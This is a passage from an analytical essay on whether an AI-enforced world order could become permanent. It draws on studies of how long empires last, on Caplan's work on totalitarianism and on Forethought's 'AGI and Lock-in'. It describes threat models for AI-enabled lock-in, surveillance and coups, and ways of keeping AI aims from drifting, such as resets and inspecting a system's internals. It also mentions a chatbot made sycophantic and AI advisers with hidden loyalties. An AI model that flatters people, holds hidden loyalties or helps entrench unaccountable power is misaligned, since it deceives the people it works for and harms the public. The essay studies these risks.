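Studies of empires also give some idea of how long an order might last. Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found that an empire's chance of collapsing did not depend on its age, so one that had stood for three hundred years was as likely to collapse as one that had stood for thirty. The 41 ancient empires in his sample lasted 220 years on average, according to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*. If that pattern held exactly, about one empire in a hundred would last a thousand years.

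The reigns of Chinese emperors followed the same pattern. In *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg report that reigns between 221 BC and 1911 ended at a constant rate, with about half of reigning emperors gone within ten years. But the office of emperor survived for more than two thousand years, through many dynasties and several long periods of division.

Larger samples suggest that age does matter at first. The ecologist Marten Scheffer and his colleagues studied 324 premodern states in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023). The risk that a state would end rose for about two hundred years and then levelled off, so a few lasted for millennia. The website Resilience reports similar results for a second set of 291 states. *Cliophysics*, a study of political instability in Africa, found a different pattern in some modern countries, whose political systems were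 most likely to fail when new and again when old.

The archaeologist Timothy Kohler, one of Scheffer's co-authors, thinks that visible causes of collapse such as invasions and droughts are often "just triggers" (Washington State University, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, 2023). A healthy state might survive a drought that would bring down a weak one. If so, historians can't neatly separate the internal and external causes of a state's fall, and removing one trigger may only delay a weak state's collapse until another comes.

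*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World* simulates farming states in Europe, Asia and Africa, and gives a rough idea of what might happen to a state with no strong neighbours. About 70 percent of the simulated states ended when a growing neighbour annexed them. The other 30 percent collapsed from within, because the population grew until too many people were competing for elite positions. The largest empires had few neighbours able to invade them, but they all collapsed from within and did not last correspondingly longer. This is weak evidence about real empires, because the programmer built the cause of internal collapse into the model. An AI order might also avoid this kind of collapse by controlling its population, or by giving fewer people positions from which they could threaten it.

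### The arithmetic of permanence

Suppose, for illustration, that a regime has a 2 percent chance of falling each year. It then lasts 1/0.02 = 50 years on average. If outsiders cause 5 percent of falls, removing them lowers the yearly chance to 1.9 percent and raises the average to about 53 years. If outsiders cause half of all falls, removing them lowers the chance to 1 percent and doubles the average to 100 years.

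The result is similar if we start from the figures for empires. An average life of 220 years means a chance of falling of about 0.45 percent per year. If conquest caused 70 percent of the falls, as in the simulation, an empire with no rivals would last about 220/0.3, or 730 years.

Permanence requires a much lower rate. For a regime to have a 90 percent chance of lasting a million years, its hazard rate *h* must satisfy *e*<sup>−1,000,000*h*</sup> = 0.9, so *h* must be about one in ten million a year, or about 190,000 times lower than 2 percent. Removing outside rivals could lower the rate this far only if outsiders had caused all but about five in every million regime falls.

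A world order can't become permanent just by having no rivals, because insiders could still rebel. Either most insiders who rebel must do so because of outside pressure, or something else must stop them. Caplan argued that outside pressure does drive insiders to rebel, and Forethought argued that AI could stop them.

The historical record can't rule out permanence, because an average may hide a few very stable regimes. Suppose one order in a hundred had a one-in-ten-million chance of ending each year, and the rest had a 2 percent chance. After five hundred years, only about one in 24,000 of the ordinary orders would remain, so nearly every survivor would be one of the very stable ones. The important question is whether AI could create an order unlike any in the record.

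### Caplan's argument about successors

Caplan makes his fullest case in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). He observes that totalitarian regimes were most secure when they governed worst. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, despite famines that killed millions, and reforms came later, when life was comparatively good. He concludes that these regimes changed because their new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, not because the old policies had become impossible to sustain. Nazi Germany never reached this stage, because foreign armies destroyed it first.

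Succession is a totalitarian regime's weak point. The ruler needs an heir as committed as he is, but the candidates are senior officials, who know more about life abroad than almost anyone else in the country. What they see there weakens their faith in the system. A regime could keep them ignorant by cutting the country off, as communist Albania did, and Caplan thinks this would work for a few generations. But a closed country can't borrow ideas from abroad, so it falls behind until its neighbours can overthrow it at little risk to themselves.

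A world government's officials would have no better-run country to admire, and the government could stagnate without falling behind a rival. Caplan thinks stagnation would even help the government survive, because banning all change is easier to do correctly than banning only the changes that might weaken it.

He doubts that better surveillance of the public would make much difference, since the later Soviet Union kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The main danger to the regime is a secret sceptic who rises to the top of the party. Brain scans or genetic tests might one day find such people. A drug that stopped ageing might make succession unnecessary.

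Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. He raised this to 25 percent if the number of countries falls to one, and lowered it to 0.1 percent if the number does not fall. These figures imply that he thought the world had at most a 20 percent chance of uniting under one government, since 25 percent of any higher chance would exceed his overall estimate of 5 percent. They also imply that even a single world government would probably not become a totalitarian one that lasted a thousand years.

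80,000 Hours considers the risk "much lower" than 5 percent, without giving a figure. Part of the disagreement is about how long the regime would have to last. The organisation describes Caplan's estimate as the risk of "perpetual" totalitarianism and objects that most long-lasting tyrannies would not be perpetual, but Caplan's estimate was for a thousand years. In a later version of the page, 80,000 Hours also expects a regime that tried to lock itself in to face serious technical problems and resistance from its own citizens and the rest of the world. The rest of the world could resist only while the regime was still taking over.

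The evidence for Caplan's argument is thin. He admits that there have been few totalitarian regimes, and that the collapses in the Soviet bloc were so closely connected that they amount to a single case. Officials also have a reason to prefer a milder ruler because a tyrant may kill them. Stalin's colleagues had lived in fear of him for years, and they began releasing prisoners within a month of his death in 1953. A world dictator's officials would have the same reason to want a milder successor, even with no foreign countries.

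### The argument of *AGI and Lock-in*

Caplan's world government would still rely on people to run it. Forethought considers an institution in which AI systems at least as capable as people do all the work it needs to survive. *AGI and Lock-in* claims that such an institution is possible but does not estimate how likely anyone is to build it. The paper assumes that governments or companies can develop AGI and will invest enough in making it stable, and that the institution starts out with unchallenged economic and military power.

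The institution would first have to preserve its aims. Laws and scriptures are open to interpretation, and nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they think of a new technology. An AI system that had spent years discussing the founders' views with them could answer such questions later. Computers can also keep the institution's files intact. If a computer stores five copies of a rule and follows the majority, and each copy independently has a 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted, the chance that three or more go wrong is about one in 100,000. Adding copies reduces that chance further, and keeping them in different parts of the world prevents a single fire or earthquake from destroying them all.

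Next, the institution would need staff who stayed loyal. Svolik's figures show that dictators mostly fall to insiders, and many popular revolts succeed because soldiers refuse to shoot. AI systems that shared the institution's aims would not overthrow it or refuse to shoot. They also would not age or retire, so it would never have to train a new generation of officials. Forethought thinks such an institution could get AI systems to share its aims more easily than a company can today, because it would not have to hurry to beat competitors and could test every system at length.

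Finally, the institution would have to suppress challengers. Having an AI system watch every person might not cost much. Forethought reported that in 2022, hardware with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour, or some $88,000 a year. The price of computing has fallen between sixfold and three-hundredfold per decade. If it fell a hundredfold, the hardware for each watcher would cost less than $900 a year. Forethought thinks such close surveillance would probably be unnecessary, since the institution would mainly need to stop people from building powerful weapons or leaving Earth without permission.

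Forethought is not equally confident of every step.

| Claim | Forethought's confidence |
|---|---|
| An institution could store complex aims without loss | "Solid" |
| Its AI systems could share those aims and keep them | Somewhat less certain |
| It could survive natural disasters and suppress challengers | "Solid", except against alien civilisations |
| It could last millions of years on Earth | Especially confident, because it could allow everything to stagnate |
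| It could last trillions of years | More likely than not, unless aliens interfere |

It also allows for exceptions. A cyberattack might do more damage to a highly centralised world than to a divided one. If every institution that thought carefully about ethics would eventually reach the same conclusions, only those that refused to do so could preserve other values. And a permanent institution could still allow change in one respect that its founders chose, such as the result of an election.

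The claim about natural disasters depends on machines being much harder to destroy than people. Forethought cites an estimate by Ord that the risk of natural disasters destroying humanity or permanently ruining civilisation is about 1 in 10,000 this century, or one in a million a year. At that rate, the chance of surviving a million years would be about 37 percent. A 90 percent chance would require a rate ten times lower. But most large asteroids and volcanic eruptions would threaten people by filling the air with dust and killing crops. An AI system with nuclear power does not need crops, so a much lower rate is plausible for it.

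An institution could reach this stability gradually. Its founders might make it secure for a few decades and use that time to make it secure for centuries. If its yearly risk of falling began at 2 percent and halved every ten years, the yearly risks would never add up to more than about 0.29, giving it roughly a three in four chance of never falling. If the risk halved only every fifty years, the chance would be about one in four. These figures are invented, but they show that most of the danger would come early and that the speed of improvement would matter a great deal.

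In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill argues more broadly that AI-run institutions, an end to ageing and the ability to design future minds could stop the effects of what people do now from fading over thousands of years. Many people assume that, short of human extinction, all such effects will fade. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that these changes might fix the world's values even if nobody was trying to, because there would be no new generations with different views and no new technologies to unsettle society. The argument therefore applies to good arrangements as well as tyrannies.

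### Would ending old age help?

Caplan thinks that if medicine had kept Stalin and Mao healthy, they would probably still be in power. But *AGI and Lock-in* cites a then-unpublished analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer if nobody aged.

Both could be right, because Stalin was not an average dictator. Suppose a ruler has a 7 percent chance each year of losing power and a 3 percent chance of dying of old age. He rules for ten years on average, and without old age he would rule for about fourteen (1/0.07). A ruler who has broken all his rivals might have only a 1 percent chance a year of losing power. Without old age, his average rule would rise from 25 years to 100.

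A world ruler with loyal AI systems would be more like this second man. Even so, a 1 percent hazard rate is about 100,000 times too high for him to last a million years. Medicine can't protect an immortal ruler from assassins or his own colleagues, so he would still need AI systems to do that.

### Decay without an enemy

A tyranny may need enemies, as Orwell's superstates and many long-lived revolutionary governments did. A reader of Caplan's Econlib blog used this point to defend a democratic world government, arguing that a would-be despot would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse for taking extraordinary powers. The fourteenth-century historian Ibn Khaldun thought that ruling families lost their solidarity as they grew used to comfort, and that few dynasties lasted more than about 120 years.

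A world government could invent an enemy by blaming its failures on secret traitors, as Stalin did during his purges, when no foreign army was attacking. But accusing its own officials makes them afraid of one another, while a real invader gives them a reason to stick together.

AI staff that shared the order's aims would keep working without enemies or comfort to motivate them, but the people giving them orders might still lose interest in ruling. In a government staffed by people, ambitious subordinates would then take over. AI systems could instead keep enforcing their last instructions, so a bored ruler's regime might last longer than an energetic ruler's.

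### Rulers who hear no bad news

Caplan notes that people in totalitarian regimes are afraid to report bad news, because predicting a disaster can look like disloyalty. Stalin ignored clear warnings that Hitler was about to invade the Soviet Union, and Hitler made a disastrous mistake by declaring war on the United States.

Under a world government, people might not dare to report a disaster such as a pandemic or a crop failure. Totalitarian governments can deal effectively with problems they take seriously, as Stalin's did when he made building an atomic bomb a priority, but it is hard to get the ruler to take the right problem seriously.

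AI systems would not fear prison, so they might give a ruler more honest reports than his ministers would. But a system that learns from its users' approval can learn to flatter them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it had made the chatbot too eager to agree. A ruler could test his AI advisers by comparing their past forecasts with events, but he would have to want to know when he had been wrong. An AI order that nobody commanded would have no ruler to flatter, though its own errors about the world might go uncorrected for longer.

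### Drift in the aims of AI systems

Even if an instruction is copied perfectly, the AI systems following it may come to interpret it differently. To be useful, these systems must learn about a changing world. People's values seem to be bound up with their habits and beliefs, so learning can change them, and the same may be true of AI. *AGI and Lock-in* treats this as the least certain part of its argument and acknowledges that it can't rule out every source of drift.

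Its main remedy is to reset systems often to a version the institution has already tested. For a hard question, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original system, explain the situation to each in a different order and let them compare answers. If they disagreed, the institution could choose a safe option and avoid the question in future. Copies with less experience could supervise those with more, and researchers could examine the systems' internal calculations for signs of disloyalty.

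Majority votes remove only errors that differ from copy to copy. In the example of the five stored rules, the chance of failure was tiny because each copy went wrong independently. If all five systems had the same flaw, or met the same persuasive argument, they would go wrong together. Giving them different information helps, but it might not reveal a flaw they all shared from the start.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes another difficulty with making software last. As programmers keep adapting a large program to new conditions, it becomes harder to change, until writing a new one takes less work. He expected artificial minds to lose flexibility with experience in the same way. Resetting them would restore their flexibility, but an old mind with no experience might understand a much-changed world badly.

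Forethought suggests that an institution could keep its AI systems' aims from drifting by forbidding new technology and even philosophical research, so that the systems never had to handle a question their founders had not considered. The institution would then be unable to deal with some new dangers, and if it stopped progress too soon, it could not escape the eventual end of life on Earth. Stagnation might still work for a few million years. Nobody has watched a capable AI system run for decades, so there is no direct evidence of how quickly its aims would drift.

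### Quarrels among those in command

If people command the AI systems, they can still fall out with one another. Svolik explains why this happens so often in dictatorships. A dictator who shares power with allies is always tempted to take more of it, and no court or police force can enforce their agreement, so the allies can only threaten to overthrow him. They also work in secret, so they may misread what he is doing and strike too early or too late. Regular meetings with formal rules, such as those of China's Politburo Standing Committee, make cheating easier to spot.

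AI systems might supply the missing authority. Forethought suggests that people with different aims could agree on a compromise, design AI systems to uphold it and give those systems the weapons to enforce it. If a member of a ruling council then tried to seize power, the army would not follow him. If this worked, it would remove the cause of most of the falls from power in Svolik's table.

However, the agreement would have to cover disputes its drafters had not foreseen, and each side would want to influence how the systems interpreted it. A single interpreter would prevent parts of the order from developing different readings and fighting over them, but whoever corrupted it would control everything. Forethought suggests using several interpreters that settle their differences before anyone acts on them.

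Without such an agreement, AI systems might make coups easier. A plotter today has to persuade many officers, any of whom may betray him. If the AI systems obey whoever holds certain passwords, he may need only the passwords. A ruler with sole command would have no partners to quarrel with, but when he died or lost his mind there might be no accepted way to replace him.

### What would remain after the fall

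The better an order withstood ordinary dangers, the worse an event might have to be to destroy it. Forethought points out that an institution with copies of its systems and supplies all over the world could rebuild after any local disaster. Unless its own rulers or systems changed their minds, only worldwide destruction would end it.

Ruined countries have often had help from outside. After 1945 the Allies ran Germany and sent it food, and the United States gave and lent money to rebuild the western part. A world that had just lost its only government would have no outside help. If machines had done all the work for centuries, few people would know how to grow food or run a power station without them. An order that lasted only a few hundred years could therefore still be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense.

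Some dictatorships have ended much more gently. In November 1976, a year after the death of Francisco Franco, Spain's unelected parliament voted to replace itself with an elected one. This worked because the army and the civil service went along with the change. In an AI order, a similar vote would have no effect unless the systems enforcing the old rules accepted new ones.

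## Could a single world order keep substitutes for outside checks?

The founders of a world order could try to keep it possible for people to change it, for example with self-governing regions or powers that lapse after a set time. These would substitute for the checks that foreign countries provide now. But a single order would be risky even with these substitutes, so its founders would need a strong reason to create it.

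### What separate states can't do

The rivalry that pushed Prussia to free its serfs came with wars that killed several million Europeans. Bostrom pointed out that arms races are costly even when they don't end in war, and that no state can safely stop on its own. He also feared a race to settle space that used up the resources there, and competition that slowly changed people in ways nobody wanted. A single state might also gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else. If countries had already agreed to form a singleton, they might share the technology's benefits more fairly.

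Bostrom (2019) made a stronger argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that the urn contains a black ball. According to *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, he counted a disaster as devastating if it killed at least 15 percent of the world's people or cut world output by more than half for over a decade.

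In one of his examples, anybody can make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and batteries. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city regardless of the punishment, the world would have about 8,000 such people. In another example, a country can destroy its rival's weapons without suffering retaliation, so each government has a reason to strike before the other does.

Making people less violent would not help much against the homemade weapon. Suppose each attacker could kill somewhere between a million people and everyone alive, with each tenfold step in that range equally likely. Halving the number of attackers would prevent devastation only if the number each could kill fell within a particular twofold range, where all the attackers together would cause devastation but half of them would not. That twofold range covers 0.30 of the 3.9 tenfold steps, so halving the attackers would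 prevent devastation in about 8 percent of cases, which agrees with Bostrom's estimate of 5 or 10 percent.

He concluded that general protection would require powers the world lacks. States would have to be able to stop almost any individual from preparing an attack, and some global authority would have to be able to stop states from attacking one another or neglecting their policing. He imagined everyone wearing a neck tag with cameras and microphones, while AI software watched for suspicious behaviour. He calculated that this would cost $140 per person each year, or less than 1 percent of world output.

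This scheme would stop bomb-makers, but it would also remove havens for dissidents. Bostrom compared a country that refused to watch its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. Other countries would have grounds to make it comply, and dissidents could then find no country where the police weren't watching them.

Bostrom did not say whether the protection would be worth having overall. He said the strength of his argument depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true, and he acknowledged that if a harmful ideology captured a world government set up to prevent disaster, it could be "game over for political progress".

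Many global problems also don't need a world government. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, who wrote the Cato Institute's case against one, argues that a few major powers can often solve a problem themselves. Most greenhouse gases come from a handful of large economies, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 greatly reduced the pollution that damages the ozone layer. But such an agreement would not be enough against a weapon anyone could build, since an attacker could work in any country that hadn't signed.

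The disagreement therefore depends on whether a kind of weapon that nobody has yet discovered is possible. Waiting to find out is also risky, because a worldwide policing system would take years to build and the warning might come only days before the first attack.

### Is a world state inevitable?

The political scientist Alexander Wendt argues in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) that states will eventually unite whether or not anyone plans it. He starts from the idea that people and nations want others to recognise them as equals with rights. States that deny one another this recognition fight, and the fighting becomes more destructive as weapons improve.

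In Wendt's account, states that begin as enemies come to accept one another's right to exist, though they still fight limited wars. They later settle disputes peacefully, and then promise to defend one another. That promise is unstable because a member could leave and rearm, so they eventually give a common authority the sole right to decide when anyone may use force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) notes that Wendt's world state could leave culture, the economy and local politics alone, and would not have to abolish national armies.

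Wendt did not expect a despotic world state to last. If Germany and its allies had conquered the world, he argued, the conquered peoples would have either broken away or won recognition as equals. Holding down people who want to be free takes a lot of resources, and, following the philosopher Hegel, he thought a master can't get much satisfaction from the respect of a slave.

But Wendt also acknowledged that unequal societies have survived for long periods because people feared for their lives, believed they deserved no better or could not organise. AI systems that watched and policed people cheaply would make revolt harder. A ruler might also not care whether his subjects' respect was sincere. If so, the struggle for recognition could help create a world state and then fail to keep it free.

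The political scientist Vaughn Shannon objected to the word "inevitable". In his exchange with Wendt, *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (Shannon and Wendt 2005), he argued that people's choices shape politics and that they might choose differently. Wendt thought that a shock from outside the system could break up a world state for a time, but that the same pressures would then rebuild it.

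### Kant, Rawls and Somin against world government

Immanuel Kant wanted to abolish war, but in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he preferred a federation of free states to a universal monarchy. He thought laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. His ideal was a world republic of free and equal citizens, but he didn't think states would accept one.

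The best reply to Kant is that distance no longer weakens government as it did in the eighteenth century. Wendt made this point before AI could do much, and it is stronger now. But it addresses only Kant's prediction that a world government would collapse into anarchy. If a world despot's orders took effect everywhere at once, his rule would be less likely to collapse, and his subjects would be worse off than Kant feared. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*, argues that Kant lived before war could destroy humanity, so a world of separate states seemed safer to him than it would today.

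In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the American philosopher John Rawls followed Kant in expecting a world government to be either a global despotism or a fragile empire whose regions repeatedly fought for their freedom. A fragile empire would not be permanent, so only the despotism supports the fear of an endless tyranny.

Rawls was writing about a world government with the legal powers of an ordinary central government, and critics say there are other possibilities. The philosopher Debra Satz called the choice between sovereign states and an all-powerful world state a false one. Thomas Pogge, another philosopher, proposed that a world authority make the final decision on some matters and national governments on others. This is a good reply if the division lasts, but Rawls could answer that somebody must settle disputes about who decides what, and that they could gradually take more power.

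Somin objects to losing the chance to emigrate because he thinks emigration gives people more control over their government than voting does. A single voter almost never decides an election, but a family that moves gets the government it has chosen, so it has more reason to find out which country is well run. He also thinks voters would understand even less about governing the whole world than they do about governing their own country.

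He also worries that a democratic world government would eventually become a dictatorship. He supposes a 1 percent chance of this each year, which comes to 63 percent over a century. He gives the figure as 37 percent, but that is the chance that democracy survives (0.99<sup>100</sup> is about 0.37). The 1 percent is invented, and he puts the chance that a world government would become totalitarian within a century or two at far less than half.

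Somin acknowledges that a world government might let people move more freely than they can now. Hundreds of millions of people can't get a visa for the country where they would like to live, and a world government could open every border. But it could also close them again, and many national governments already restrict movement within their own territory. China, for example, ties access to schools and welfare to a household's registered home.

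### Free movement between regions

Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might deliberately keep an "internal ecology" of different societies. The economist Charles Tiebout described in 1956 how such variety could work among towns. Each town offers its own mix of taxes and services, and people move to the one that suits them. A town that wastes money loses residents, so officials learn what people want without holding a vote.

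Tiebout's model assumes that people know what each town offers, have many towns to choose from and can move freely. It also assumes that they live on dividends, so they don't have to live near a job. This last assumption was unrealistic in 1956, but could become true if AI systems did most of the work and everyone received a share of the profits. But a world government that paid the dividends could stop paying people who moved to a region it disliked.

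The philosopher Robert Nozick extended the idea to whole ways of life in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his "framework for utopia", people may found any kind of community, including a strict religious or communist one, but nobody may force others to join or stop them from leaving. A central authority protects the right to leave and keeps communities from attacking one another. Nozick referred readers to existing work on federations and the separation of powers for how to control that authority.

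Hong Kong shows how much a territory's autonomy depends on the central government. In 1984 China promised Britain that Hong Kong could keep its own laws and freedoms until 2047. In 2020 China imposed a national security law, and the police arrested most of the leading opposition politicians. Britain could not make China keep its promise, but it offered visas to millions of Hongkongers, and more than 100,000 moved to Britain.

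A world government could abolish a region's self-rule in the same way, and its people would have no other government to take them in. Free movement between regions would still protect people against a bad local ruler, but it would restrain the centre only if the regions had enough power of their own to jointly refuse its orders.

### Divided control of armies and AI systems

Regions could keep their own armed forces, as American states keep the National Guard. In September 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the Guard to keep nine black students out of a high school in Little Rock. President Dwight Eisenhower took command of the Guard and sent in paratroopers, and the students went to class. In this case local control of soldiers protected racial segregation rather than freedom, and the president could end that control with an order.

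If a region's army were strong enough to defy the centre, the centre could not revoke the region's rights so easily. But the order would then have military rivals inside its borders and would no longer be a singleton, and the regions might go to war with one another. If the regional armies were too weak to resist the centre, the order would be a singleton, but the armies would offer little protection. Regional forces therefore cannot act as a military check on the centre while leaving it completely secure.

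The founders could instead divide control of the AI systems that govern. For example, changing the systems' instructions might require the consent of several officials, each holding part of a key. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, give a calculation for a project that several governments run together. If each leader has a 20 percent chance of wanting to make the project autocratic, and four would have to agree, the chance that all four do is 0.2<sup>4</sup>, or 0.16 percent.

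They call this a very simplified model, and it assumes the four leaders act independently. A war or a terrorist attack could make all of them want emergency powers at once. The leaders might also rely on AI advisers from the same company, which could share a flaw or a hidden loyalty. If a shared cause like these had even a 2 percent chance of swaying all four, it would be a bigger danger than all the independent failures combined.

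AI systems could also protect a right against everyone, including the rulers. Systems built to keep borders open could refuse a president's order to close them, and no official could revoke the right. The same stability that makes a tyranny dangerous would protect the right, but it would also make mistakes hard for later generations to correct, so the founders would have to describe the right correctly at the start. If the rulers could amend the instructions, they could also abolish the right.

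### Expiry dates and review

An expiry date limits how long the founders' mistakes can last. MacAskill and Hadshar recommend that any government that grows out of an AGI project begin with temporary rules, because people could design a better government later with the help of AI systems.

An expiry date on a ruler's powers is useful only if the people who decide on renewal are free to refuse. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without its approval for four years. By 1937 Hitler had banned every party except his own. Parliament renewed the law that year and again in 1939, and in 1943 Hitler extended it by decree.

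Even free governments tend to renew arrangements that protect them from something frightening. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970 for twenty-five years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, so the countries without nuclear weapons could no longer demand faster disarmament in return for renewing it.

The satellite organisation Intelsat is a more encouraging case, and Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes copying it. The United States held a majority of votes under the interim agreement of 1964, but gave it up under the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973. The United States had a reason to compromise because its partners were independent states that could build their own satellites. A country whose AI was far ahead of everyone else's might have no such reason.

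The rulers of an AI order could program its systems to stop obeying them on a set date unless voters approved an extension. This would be harder to ignore than an expiry date written into law. But if the same systems ran the power stations and guarded dangerous laboratories, few voters would dare to refuse the extension. To make refusal a real choice, the founders would need a second set of institutions ready to take over.

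### Archives and a free press

In a world without foreign countries, newspapers and archives would be people's main evidence that life could be different. A government could close the newspapers. Hong Kong's government forced *Apple Daily* to close in June 2021 by freezing its assets and arresting its editors. Before it closed, readers had begun copying its articles to computers abroad, which the Hong Kong police could not search.

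Scattered copies would protect an archive against a local censor, but not against a world government that could order every copy destroyed. Secret alterations are easier to guard against, because a computer can turn a document into a short code, called a hash, that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. People who had recorded the original code could show that the document was no longer the same, but they would still need the freedom to publish in order to tell others.

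People would also have to want to read the archive. Most of the Beijing students who received free access to foreign news did not look for it until researchers paid them, and a world government might not need to censor an archive that hardly anyone read. A law requiring schools to teach from it would help, as long as the government did not choose the lessons.

### Proposals for governing advanced AI

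Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would limit how states or companies develop AI. The most important difference between them is whether they create a body that can force a country to obey.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a project with the sole right to build the most advanced AI. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chip manufacturing. Members would ban building the most advanced AI outside the project. Other countries that agreed to do the same would receive cheap access to the project's AI, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. The rest would lose all AI-related trade.

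The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and could take most decisions alone. Releasing the AI model or changing its basic aims would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other countries could therefore block these decisions, but they could never outvote the United States.

Forethought would give every founding government a switch to shut down the project's data centres, to prevent the United States from seizing the project. It would also divide the encrypted AI model among those governments, so that nobody could use it unless two-thirds of them agreed. These protections are better than a treaty clause because they would work even if an American president ignored the treaty. But half of the data centres would be in the United States, and soldiers might disconnect the switches. The threat to shut down the rest would also no longer deter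 the Americans once they had a working copy of the model and enough computers of their own.

The arrangement would be temporary, with permanent rules due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner, but by then the project might already be the world's most powerful organisation. MacAskill and Hadshar think the first AGI project could become a world government in practice if progress were fast enough, without anyone deciding that it should. The separate armies that now protect its members and their neighbours might then do little to defend them.

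Other campaigners want to stop such a project from starting. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. States could enforce a ban among themselves by having inspectors check chip factories and large data centres. If the inspectors only reported what they found, every country would keep its own army, borders and newspapers.

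The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in this way and has no troops. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Because members can always abandon an agreement like this, it is unlikely to become a tyranny, but it may also fail to achieve its purpose.

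An organisation that controlled computing power could be anything from a weak inspectorate that only counted chips to a body that owned them all and was strong enough to rule the world. A body that owned every chip would resemble the authority that the United States proposed in the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have owned the world's uranium mines and dangerous nuclear plants. The Soviet Union rejected that proposal, partly because it would have removed the Soviet veto over punishments.

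An organisation that could switch off AI chips in any country would gain power as countries came to depend on AI, even if its rules never changed. A shutdown today would be a serious nuisance, but in a country whose hospitals, banks and weapons all depended on AI, the threat of one might bring down the government. Two rival groups of states could each hold half of the shutdown codes, but this would protect countries only while the groups remained rivals.

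Some AI companies have also urged developers to agree on the pace of their work. A voluntary agreement would have no power over governments, and any company could leave it. It would be dangerous mainly if governments made it compulsory and let the largest companies decide who could compete with them.

The table shows what would happen to each outside check if the arrangement worked as its designers intended.

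| Arrangement | Military rivalry | Emigration | Havens | Outside comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World dictatorship enforced by AI | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| World federation with self-governing regions and free movement | Lost | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened |
| Separate states under a global enforcer, with the universal surveillance Bostrom describes | Lost | Weakened | Lost | Weakened |
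| International AGI project with a lasting lead | Weakened | Kept | Weakened | Kept |
| Organisation able to switch off computing in any country | Weakened | Kept | Weakened | Kept |
| Treaty limiting AI, with inspectors who only report | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Voluntary pacing agreement between companies | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

In the federation, people could still move, hide from a local ruler and compare regions, but none of this would restrain the central government. An AGI project or a computing authority could press a country to hand over an exile, even if nobody had created it for that purpose. If AI made rulers less dependent on their workers, emigration would restrain them less under every arrangement, including the treaty.

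An arrangement can also change after countries have joined it. Somin notes that central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have gained power over time, often during crises. States could forbid their AI inspectors to hold weapons or switches, but after a serious breach of the treaty, many people would want the inspectors to have both.
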